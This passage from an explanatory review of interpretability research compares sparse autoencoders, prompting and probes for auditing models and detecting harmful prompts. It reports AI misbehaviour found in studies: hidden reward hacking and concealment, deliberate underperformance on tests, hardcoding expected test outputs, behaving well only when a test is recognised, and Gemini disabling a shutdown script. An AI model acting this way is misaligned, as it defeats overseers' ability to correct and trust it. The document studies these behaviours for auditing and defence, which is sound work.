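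Such a search tests so many latents that its results need a second check on a fresh set of headlines. If none of 10,000 latents were related to clicks, about 100 would still pass a statistical test at the 1% level by chance. Most of these would fail the second check.

Peng and colleagues' other main example is research on what a language model represents while it works, for instance after it has written the first line of a poem. Google DeepMind also counts the discovery that models plan ahead when writing poems as a success of SAEs, although that discovery came from a related method, cross-layer transcoders. Nanda makes the same distinction as Peng and colleagues. He calls SAEs "pretty great" for suggesting hypotheses he didn't expect, but says steering vectors and linear probes work better when he already knows the concept.

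The distinction fits the published results fairly well, though Peng and colleagues drew it after seeing them, and they acknowledge some recent successes with known concepts. It also leaves out the comparison needed to show that SAEs are the right tool for discovery. People can also come up with hypotheses about unknown problems by talking to the model, reading its answers or asking another model for ideas. Researchers have to compare SAEs with these methods, which are more relevant alternatives here than linear probes.

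### Auditing models with hidden behaviour

In 2025 Anthropic tested this kind of search by training a model to exploit flaws in how its training scored its answers, known as reward hacking, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden objective.

Google DeepMind cites the extraction of a hidden goal as evidence that SAEs are good for discovery, but notes that the game's players received a dataset with a small share of obviously suspicious training documents, so some solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. It isn't clear that the same approach would work on a model whose developers hadn't planted the problem.

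A game with one model and four teams also can't show which tools work best, and people can't play again once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human players with an AI agent. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or inventing citations about AI safety. They implanted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations that demonstrated it or with 40,000 invented documents that described it. They also used two methods, one more effective than the other, to train the models not to confess, which gave them 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

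The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated one model at a time and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if a language model judged that any of the ten described that behaviour. The agent could always chat with the model it was investigating, and the researchers added one tool at a time to see how much it helped. They ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool.

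Three of the tools change how the agent prompts the model. With text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. With user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. With prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. The researchers tested each tool in a plain version and in one where a helper model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the results.

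| Tool added to ordinary chat | Hidden behaviour found |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The SAE tool ran 50 general questions through the model, listed the 50 most active latents at each token, and used a language model to discard tokens whose latents had no common theme. It gave little benefit on any type of model.

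The SAE tool did help in one case, with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation whenever users brought up specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. With the SAE tool, the agent identified it in 8, because active latents for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. But prefilling and text completion with a helper model each succeeded in 15 runs, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe activations in words, succeeded in 14.

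In other cases, the agent failed to make good use of the latents. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. The SAE tool provided a good clue by listing latents for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

These results are evidence against the view that SAEs are the best tool for finding unknown problems, because the agent had no list of concepts to choose from and did best with prompting. But the comparison favoured prompting in one respect, because a helper model wrote varied prompts for the prompting tools, while the SAE tool always used the same 50 general questions. Without the varied prompts, the prompting tools were no better than chat alone. A latent for AI regulation, for example, may stay inactive until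 somebody mentions the subject, so an SAE tool with tailored prompts might have done better.

The success of text completion may also depend on how the researchers trained the models. On models trained with invented documents, text completion with a helper found the behaviour in 83% to 87% of runs, perhaps because the models partly reproduced those documents. A model that learned an unwanted behaviour in ordinary training might have no such documents to reproduce. No tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and then had the more effective training against confession.

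Prompting doesn't always work either. In another auditing game from 2025, some models deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities, and players who could only prompt the models couldn't tell which ones.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic vision

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team proposed a general rule for choosing and judging such research. The team wants the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) to go well. It recommends that each project have a "North Star", an intermediate goal that clearly serves this aim, and a proxy task that researchers can try on current models and score objectively.

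A proxy task in this sense is very similar to a downstream task and quite different from a proxy measure such as reconstruction error. To judge a proxy task, researchers should ask whether success would convince them that they had moved closer to the North Star. The task can be about understanding, such as finding a model's hidden goal or predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving people.

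The team also recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and developing new ones only when those fail. It admits that interpretability researchers, including its own members, are biased towards sophisticated techniques.

Its main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. According to Google DeepMind, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0% because it had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers computed a direction for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts. According to Nanda, one prompt stated that the model was in a test and the other that it was talking to a real user. When the researchers subtracted this direction from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned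 behaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple subtraction, although researchers had hoped they would find cleaner directions for abstract concepts.

The 8% figure needs some caution because the direction might contain something related to misbehaviour as well as awareness of the test. Subtracting it could then have caused the misbehaviour instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind mentions this possibility but doubts it happened. Subtracting unrelated directions of the same length would show whether any disturbance of that size has a similar effect, but it wouldn't rule out that the original direction mixes the two concepts.

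In another example, the team investigated Gemini 2.5 Pro's behaviour by reading its reasoning and changing its prompt, without using its internals. While solving a series of maths problems, the model sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. This looked like an attempt to avoid being switched off. The researchers found from its reasoning that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they stated in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority, it always complied.

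### The case for full understanding

Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defends the older goal "to fully understand how neural networks work". He compares pragmatic methods to finding a bug by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal several of the programmer's wrong assumptions at once. Full understanding matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, as when a model that behaves well might be scheming.

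Gao also worries about future models, which may be very different from current ones. He writes that if a safety method works and nobody knows why, "you really have no idea when it might suddenly stop working". He thinks that many pragmatic methods will certainly fail at some point and that their supporters are hoping they will last long enough.

He doesn't accept that ambitious research lacks objective feedback. Researchers can write explanations of when a model's features are active, replace the real activations with ones predicted from the explanations, and check whether the model still performs as well. They can also disable everything outside the small circuit that supposedly produces a behaviour and check whether the behaviour remains. By his account, every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so researchers use weaker versions and try to make them stricter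 over time.

To show progress, Gao compares circuits for behaviours of similar complexity. One that researchers described in 2022 had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. His team's recent circuits need only about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because his team trained new models designed to be easy to interpret, while the earlier circuit came from an existing model. Parts chosen at random from the new models are also much harder to interpret than the circuits his team selected.

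A commenter on Gao's post doubted that the goal is achievable, because a large model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. The commenter argued that answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. They saw little reason to distinguish ambitious researchers' work from pragmatic interpretability if those researchers settle for answers that are more reliable but not certain.

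Google DeepMind thinks ambitious research should continue, and that people should judge it by its results on tasks rather than by how closely its explanations approximate a network. But an intervention can succeed on a task even when the explanation behind it is wrong. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe one known way this can happen.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, but has no effect on the output. The output is three times the second coordinate, which is always 0 in ordinary use. A researcher believes that the direction u = (1, 1)/√2 carries sentiment, and tests this by giving a negative review the same value along u as a positive one:

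new activation = (−1, 0) + [(1, 0)·u − (−1, 0)·u] u = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The output changes from 0 to 3, so the experiment appears to confirm the researcher's belief. But the model never uses this route on its own, because the first coordinate does nothing and the second is always zero. The result is good enough for an engineer who only wants to change the output, but it would lead someone who wants to know how the model works to a false conclusion.

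### Curiosity and practical results

Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, makes a different case for research without an immediate use. In 1609 Galileo showed the Venetian Senate that his improved telescope could reveal distant ships, a clear advantage for a naval power. He then looked at the planets, although there was "no practical reason to point a telescope at the sky", and saw the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks AI gives people a similar opportunity to study what thinking is, because for the first time they can take apart an intelligence other than their own.

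A reader objected that Galileo wasn't idly curious, since he hoped to settle a major scientific dispute about the planets. Bau agreed and revised the text. So the example supports curiosity guided by an important question, which is closer to Google DeepMind's view than it first seems. The Google DeepMind team also allows exploratory projects but recommends stopping after a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, to look for a task that confirms the findings.

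One commenter on the team's post thought that planning for impact in this way would discourage major discoveries, because Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world. The team concedes that undirected research may produce more of the most important insights, and its members disagree about how much of this research the field needs. The team still expects researchers to do too much of it, because many find it the most appealing kind of work.

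The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to comparing interpretability methods with simple baselines. It argues that interpretability takes extra effort, and if people judge it only against prompting and other easier methods, the research that survives will be whatever scored well, whether or not it produced any understanding. This objection is weaker for tasks that test understanding, such as finding a model's hidden goal. But *AuditBench* shows that prompting can outperform interpretability methods even on those tasks, and a correct answer found by prompting may reveal very little about the model's internal workings.

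*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a response to both Google DeepMind and Gao, argues that each side is partly right. It agrees with the pragmatic side that research has to be tied to a model's behaviour and to data.

### When a proxy task drifts from its goal

The pragmatic approach is vulnerable to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model explicitly thinks something like "I should lie now". The detector could get a perfect score on a benchmark full of such thoughts and still miss a model that deceives more carefully. Harmful-intent probes have the same weakness when they score almost perfectly on familiar datasets but miss most harmful requests in others.

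The team replies that researchers should keep looking for flaws in their own proxy tasks, test on different data, and change or replace a task when it no longer tracks the North Star. This is sensible, but the team doesn't explain how researchers would notice that a task had stopped tracking a goal that concerns future models, which nobody can test yet.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran into the problem within a single project. Running the full agent for every design decision would have been impractical, so they developed their tools with a quicker test of whether a tool's output contained useful information about the hidden behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but didn't help the agent, either because it hardly used them or because their output distracted it from questions that would have worked. They could detect the mismatch because they also ran the full audit, but nobody can do the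 equivalent for a model that doesn't exist yet.

Prefilling may turn out to be another case. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued that it works on current models because they don't account for the possibility that someone else wrote part of their response, and that more capable models will be harder to fool. The commenter suggested teaching models about prefilling and testing auditing tools on those models. Google DeepMind is more cautious about artificially constructed models because their quirks may not resemble anything in real ones, and wants researchers to justify using them more convincingly before relying on them.

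## How to design a fair comparison

Researchers can agree on how to compare two detectors even if they disagree about the purpose of interpretability. Many of the conflicting results so far came from weak baselines, test data that resembled the training data, or researchers choosing the winner after seeing the test scores. Suppose a company wants to know whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) probe would detect harmful intent in its users' prompts better than simpler methods. It can avoid these mistakes by settling its procedure before anyone computes a test score.

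### Fixing the label

The company first has to decide whether "harmful" describes the prompt or the model's answer. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) had seven open models answer about 6,000 prompts, and used a language model to judge whether each answer complied with a malicious request. The prompts' original labels matched these judgements on only 50.46% of 41,944 prompt-answer pairs, mostly because the models answered malicious prompts safely. The original labels were also inconsistent, because "malicious" meant a harmful request in one source and a prompt injection in others. For harmful intent, the label should depend on the prompt alone.

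At least two people should then label each test prompt independently, using a written definition. The share of prompts on which they agree can be misleading, because two people who call nearly everything harmless will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people checked 1,050 of the answers for Mishra and colleagues. One called 161 harmful and the other 103. They agreed on 92.57% of the answers, but random labelling at those rates would produce 77.87% agreement, so κ = (0.9257 − 0.7787) / (1 − 0.7787) = 0.664. The counts imply that they agreed on only 93 of the 171 answers that at least one of them called harmful.

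People agree less on borderline prompts. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, had six university students label 1,275 prompts that were hard for a group of text classifiers. Kappa was 0.55, and the students' labels differed from the original dataset's on 27.5% of the prompts. A student labelled one prompt, which asked for an insult for someone with a hairy back, "completely harmful", but another person might just call it rude. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) reports a kappa of 0.50 for 400 relabelled items from a dataset of chatbot conversations.

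A narrower question helps judges agree. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) separates requests for working malicious code from requests for security knowledge, and reports a kappa of 0.876 among five judges, with 0.775 on the source with the most borderline prompts. Replacing people with language models doesn't remove the disagreement. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), pairs of models gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of samples from a public safety dataset.

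Disagreement between raters limits how high a detector can meaningfully score. If two raters each independently mislabel a share e of a balanced test set, they disagree on a share 2e(1 − e) of the prompts. If they disagree on 10%, e is about 5.3%, and a perfect detector would have an accuracy of about 94.7% and an AUROC of about 0.947 against either rater's labels. If they disagree on 27.5%, those figures drop to about 83.5% and 0.835.

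A detector can score above this ceiling by learning one rater's habits if that rater labelled both the training and test data. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) describes a useful check on a classifier for tasks unrelated to harm. An independent labeller reviewed the test data, and both labellers agreed that the classifier was wrong on 89% of its mistakes, so doubtful labels could explain at most 11% of them.

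The company should run the same check before blaming its labels for apparent errors. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from Astroware, attributes most of its classifier's apparent misses to mislabelled benchmarks. This is plausible given how often people disagree about labels, but correcting labels only where a detector failed can only raise its score. A fairer review would relabel a random sample of all prompts, including those the detector got right, and hide the detector's verdicts from the reviewers. The company should also report results separately for prompts on which its raters disagreed.

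### Choosing baselines by what they can see

Each baseline should have access to something different, so that a win over it answers a specific question.

| Baseline | What it uses | What an SAE probe's win would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | The prompt's words and the training labels | The SAE probe detects more than vocabulary |
| Fine-tuned text classifier | The full text and the training labels | The main model's activations add something to the text |
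| Prompted model | The full text and a written definition | The probe adds something to the model's own judgement |
| Linear probe | Raw activations, from one token or averaged | Latents add something to raw activations |
| Attention probe | Raw activations from every token | The advantage doesn't come from better pooling |

Without word counts as a baseline, the study by Wang and colleagues would not have shown how easily wording alone separated the classes. In the pooling experiment by Kantamneni and colleagues, SAE probes looked more than twice as successful when the attention probe was left out of the comparison.

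All the trained methods should learn from the same labelled prompts. Mishra and colleagues tested Llama Guard on the full exchanges before and after fine-tuning it on their own data. Its AUPRC, a score based on precision and recall, rose from 0.252 to 0.885, the highest of the five classifiers they compared. If they had tested only the original version, almost any method trained on the new data would have looked better than Llama Guard.

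Fomin compared a probe with two ready-made detectors of prompt injection. One detector caught none of the harmful requests, and the other flagged 82.4% of the harmless prompts. The comparison can help someone choose between the finished products, but it doesn't show that activations contain more useful information than text. Comparing the probe with a text classifier trained on the same prompts would test that.

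A prompted model needs no training labels, but researchers need to choose its instructions as carefully as they choose a probe's settings. Fomin tried four sets of instructions on prompt injections hidden in emails and other material. Depending on the instructions, the model caught between 11% and 93% of the injections, and its false positive rate ranged from 1.4% to 18.9%. A researcher who tried only one set could have concluded that prompting catches almost none of the injections or almost all of them.

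The form of a fine-tuned model's answer also affects its performance. When Ferrao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to give only a label, its average F1 was 0.668, slightly below the 0.687 it reached with the best instructions and no training. Training it to describe the user's intent before giving the label raised F1 to 0.750. But this version also learned from human-written descriptions, so its advantage may come partly from the extra information. If one method in a comparison gets such descriptions, any other method that can use them should get them too.

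SAE probes have more settings than linear probes, including the choice of autoencoder and the number of latents. With four autoencoders and five possible numbers of latents, a researcher has 20 chances to find a good result before adjusting anything else. Kantamneni and colleagues limited this advantage by trying ten settings for every method. The company should set a similar limit and count the choice of layer and pooling rule as settings.

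An SAE also learns from a large amount of unlabelled text. If the company trains the SAE on text about the dangers it wants to detect, as Bricken and colleagues did with biology, it should also test a general-purpose SAE.

### Controlling for the method itself

A good score can come from parts of the method that have nothing to do with what the language model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) checked for this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, after replacing the models' weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals.

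The researchers sampled 100 latents from each SAE and had a language model describe them. To test a description, they marked some tokens in a text and asked the language model whether the marks showed where the latent was active. In many settings, SAEs on random models scored about as well as SAEs on trained models, both on this test and on reconstruction. The gap in description scores was larger for the smallest models.

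A random network can still produce latents with accurate descriptions because every occurrence of a token starts as the same vector, so a latent can respond to "poison" even if the network has learned nothing about poison. When each occurrence instead got a new random vector, description scores fell to near chance.

The usual scores didn't reflect one important difference between the latents. In trained models, latents in later layers tended to respond to a wider range of tokens, while those in random models stayed tied to one or a few. Heap and colleagues didn't test harm detection, so their results don't show how well an SAE probe on a random model would do it.

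The company can check how much its probes rely on what the model has learned by training both the SAE probe and the linear probe on a randomised copy of the model. If the SAE probe had an AUROC of 0.95 on the real model and 0.93 on the random one, most of its success would not depend on anything the model had learned. This control is most informative when harmful and harmless prompts use the same vocabulary, because a latent for a single word should then help less.

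Another control keeps the language model intact and restricts what the SAE can learn. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tests three versions of this control. One freezes the encoder at random values, another freezes the decoder at random values, and the third lets the decoder's directions change but keeps each one close to its random starting point. These restricted SAEs scored 0.69 on probing with a few latents, compared with 0.72 for ordinary SAEs, and 0.87 on automated descriptions, compared with 0.90.

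This suggests that such scores are weak evidence that an SAE has found meaningful concepts, but the restricted SAEs weren't entirely random. When the decoder was frozen, for example, the encoder could still learn. In the third version, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. A direction that began at a right angle to a concept could still reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions usually have a cosine similarity close to zero, so being able to reach 0.6 leaves a lot of room for learning.

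### Separating the data

The company should fit every detector on training data, choose settings and thresholds on validation data, and compute the final scores once, on test data from other sources. Choosing by validation score prevents the lucky wins that the quiver-of-arrows test exposed. Testing on other sources prevents the inflated scores that Fomin found with random splits.

The validation and test data should also come from different sources. Ferrao and colleagues chose among their models using validation data from two collections, and two of their five final benchmarks used other prompts from those same collections. Those two benchmarks are therefore a weaker test of how the models handle unfamiliar data than the other three.

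Both the training and test data need hard negatives, which are harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, or a detector can succeed by recognising alarming words. Astroware's researchers generated a harmless counterpart for each kind of harmful request, with the same topic and similar vocabulary but a different intent. *WildGuard* (2024) describes asking GPT-4 for harmless requests that seem harmful. One of the resulting prompts asks for the social security number of Captain Ahab, a character in *Moby Dick*. The same person or model should write both the harmful and the harmless prompts, so that a detector can't separate them by style.

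Choosing difficult prompts based on one detector's mistakes can make a comparison unfair. Suppose two detectors each misclassify 10% of prompts and their mistakes are independent. On a test set made up of the first detector's mistakes, the first would get every prompt wrong, while the second would get about 90% right. Ferrao and colleagues selected prompts that text classifiers found uncertain. This is sensible for studying ambiguity, but it would put similar classifiers at a disadvantage in a comparison with probes.

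The same bias could arise when the company makes the test harder to leave room for improvement over the baseline. If its linear probe has an AUROC of 0.999, as in Google DeepMind's harmful-intent test, the company should add whole new sources of prompts, chosen for their content, rather than individual prompts that the probe misclassified.

### Measuring uncertainty

The company should train each method with several random seeds and report the average and the spread. If it keeps only the best of 100 seeds for one method, it should do the same for the others. It should also train the SAE with several seeds, because the winning design changed between training rounds in Chanin's audit.

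Testing on a limited number of prompts adds uncertainty. Suppose detector A catches 900 of 1,000 harmful prompts and detector B catches 880. Treating these as two unrelated samples gives a 95% confidence interval for A's lead of −0.7 to 4.7 percentage points, so B might really be better.

But both detectors saw the same prompts, and the company should use that information. If A caught 30 prompts that B missed, and B caught 10 that A missed, the lead is still 20 prompts. Its standard error is now

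√(30 + 10 − 20²/1,000) / 1,000 = 0.0063

and the interval runs from about 0.8 to 3.2 points. This paired comparison shows a clear lead, because the detectors gave the same verdict on the other 960 prompts and those can't favour either one. Mishra and colleagues decline to rank four of their five classifiers because their separate intervals overlap. Their caution is reasonable, but paired intervals might have revealed differences that the separate ones hid.

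A narrow confidence interval can be misleading when many prompts come from the same source. Fomin reports a 95% interval of 0.911 to 0.915 for the linear probe's AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.836 to 0.841 for the SAE probe's. The intervals are narrow because he tested many prompts, but the prompts came from only 17 datasets. At a fixed threshold, the SAE probe was more accurate on nine of the 17. The linear probe's largest lead was on a set of prompt injections, where it was 63.1% accurate and the SAE probe was 26.1% accurate.

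A company that expects new kinds of prompts should also estimate how much the result depends on the choice of datasets. It can draw 17 datasets at random with replacement, recompute the difference between the methods, and repeat this many times. The resulting interval would probably be much wider than one computed by resampling individual prompts.

### Harmful prompts are rare

Test sets often contain about as many harmful prompts as harmless ones, but real traffic doesn't. Suppose the company receives 10 million prompts and 1 in 10,000 is harmful, which makes 1,000 harmful prompts. A detector that catches 90% of them raises 900 true alarms. Its precision, the share of alarms that are true, depends on how many of the other 9,999,000 prompts it flags:

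| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | about 100,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 900 | about 10,000 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 900 | about 1,000 | 47% |

The detector in the top row would have a precision of 98.9% on a balanced test set, but in real traffic more than 99 of every 100 alarms would be false.

Mishra and colleagues used more realistic proportions, with harmful answers in 3.66% of their pairs, so they reported AUPRC instead of AUROC. AUPRC is the area under a curve that plots precision against recall, the share of harmful cases caught. But AUPRC depends on how common harmful cases are, so a score from one dataset doesn't apply to traffic with a different rate. Their fine-tuned Llama Guard had a precision of 74.9% and a recall of 87.6%, which implies a false positive rate of about 1.1%. If those error rates stayed the same and only 1 exchange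 in 10,000 were harmful, its precision would be about 0.8%.

Measuring such low false positive rates takes many harmless prompts. A detector with a true rate of 0.01% has about a 5% chance of flagging none of 30,000 harmless prompts, so the company needs at least about that many to rule out higher rates with 95% confidence. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts, and flagging none of them would rule out only rates above about 1.2%.

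AUROC can also rank detectors in the wrong order for this use. Consider two invented ones:

- Detector A scores 80% of harmful prompts above every harmless prompt, and scatters the other 20% at random among the harmless ones. Its AUROC is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90.
- Detector B scatters all the harmful prompts at random among the highest-scoring 4% of harmless ones. Its AUROC is 0.96 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.98.

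| False positive rate | Harmful prompts A catches | Harmful prompts B catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 80% | 0.25% |
| 1% | 80.2% | 25% |
| 4% | 80.8% | 100% |

At a false positive rate of 0.01%, A would catch about 800 of the company's 1,000 harmful prompts and B only two or three, despite B's higher AUROC. But if the first stage of a cascade could pass 4% of traffic to the second, B would be the better first stage, because it would miss no harmful prompts, while A would miss almost a fifth of them.

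The company should decide how it will use the detector, set the false positive rate it can tolerate, and compare detection rates at that level. If the test set is too small for a stable result at a single false positive rate, log-space AUROC is a reasonable compromise.

### Counting the costs

Unlike linear probes, SAE probes require training an autoencoder. Fomin trained each of his linear probes in minutes, whereas Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, to train each SAE on 500 million tokens of text. At that rate, training SAEs at five levels of sparsity with three seeds each would take about 180 hours. Their language models had only about 2 billion and 8 billion parameters, so an SAE for a large commercial model could take much longer.

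A company that uses one SAE for many detectors can divide the training time among them. With 100 detectors, 12 hours of training comes to about seven minutes per detector. A company can skip the training if a public SAE exists for its model.

The computation needed to run a probe on SAE latents depends on the SAE's design. With activations of 3,500 numbers, a linear probe needs about 7,000 arithmetic operations per token, while computing all 16,000 latents of an SAE takes about 112 million. If each latent has its own fixed threshold, a probe on 20 latents can compute only those 20, using about 140,000 operations. SAEs that keep only the strongest latents on each token have to compute them all first. Even 112 million operations is far fewer than a separate language model needs, so the extra computation matters mainly in the comparison with linear probes.

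People's time can cost more than computation. The students who labelled prompts for Ferrao and colleagues took a median of 57 seconds per prompt. At that pace, reviewing the 100,000 false alarms in the earlier example would take nearly 1,600 hours, compared with about 16 hours for 1,000. Two people labelling 5,000 test prompts each would need about 160 hours in total. A small reduction in the false positive rate could therefore save more money than all the computing for an SAE probe costs.

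### Deciding what counts as success

An SAE probe can be worth using even if it isn't the most accurate detector. The company should choose its standard of success in advance and decide how to measure it:

- For higher accuracy, the probe should catch more harmful prompts than the best baseline at the chosen false positive rate, with a paired confidence interval entirely above zero.
- For equal accuracy at lower cost, the company should say how large a loss it would accept. If the limit is one percentage point, the whole interval should lie above −1. An interval that merely includes zero isn't enough, because a small test could produce one even when the probe is much worse.
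- For different errors, adding the probe to the baseline should catch more harmful prompts without raising the combined false positive rate. Almost any second detector might help a little, so the company should compare this gain with the gain from adding another simple detector, as Anthropic did when it combined its probe and language-model classifiers in pairs.
- For a useful explanation, people who see the latents should do some task better than people who see what a simpler method can show them, such as the highest-scoring training prompts. The task could be to correct false alarms.

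Claims to have produced good explanations are the easiest to make without evidence. Fomin adjusted his SAE probe's explanations to give less weight to latents that depended on a single dataset. This changed the list of the 20 most important latents for 98.1% of the prompts he examined, but he leaves testing whether people find the new lists more useful to future work. Lamsiyah and colleagues consider a latent's description weakly supported if it is based only on selected examples that activate the latent. Stronger evidence would include hard negatives and a test of whether the description distinguishes that latent from similar ones.

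*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues) proposes a broader checklist for interpretability research. Its criteria include whether a method beats standard baselines such as prompting and fine-tuning, works across different settings and seeds, gives explanations that help their intended audience, and leaves the model's other abilities intact when it intervenes on the model. The last criterion matters for steering but not for a probe that only reads activations. Requiring a method to meet every item would be too strict for harmful-intent detection, because a probe that needs little compute and catches harmful prompts a larger classifier misses can be useful even if nobody can interpret it.

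If the company waits for the results before choosing how to judge success, it will probably find a success by chance. With four standards and five test sets, it could make 20 comparisons. If the probe had no real advantage and each comparison had an independent 5% chance of a false success, the chance of at least one false success would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The company should name one standard and one test set as the main test before it sees the results, and confirm any other promising result on new prompts.
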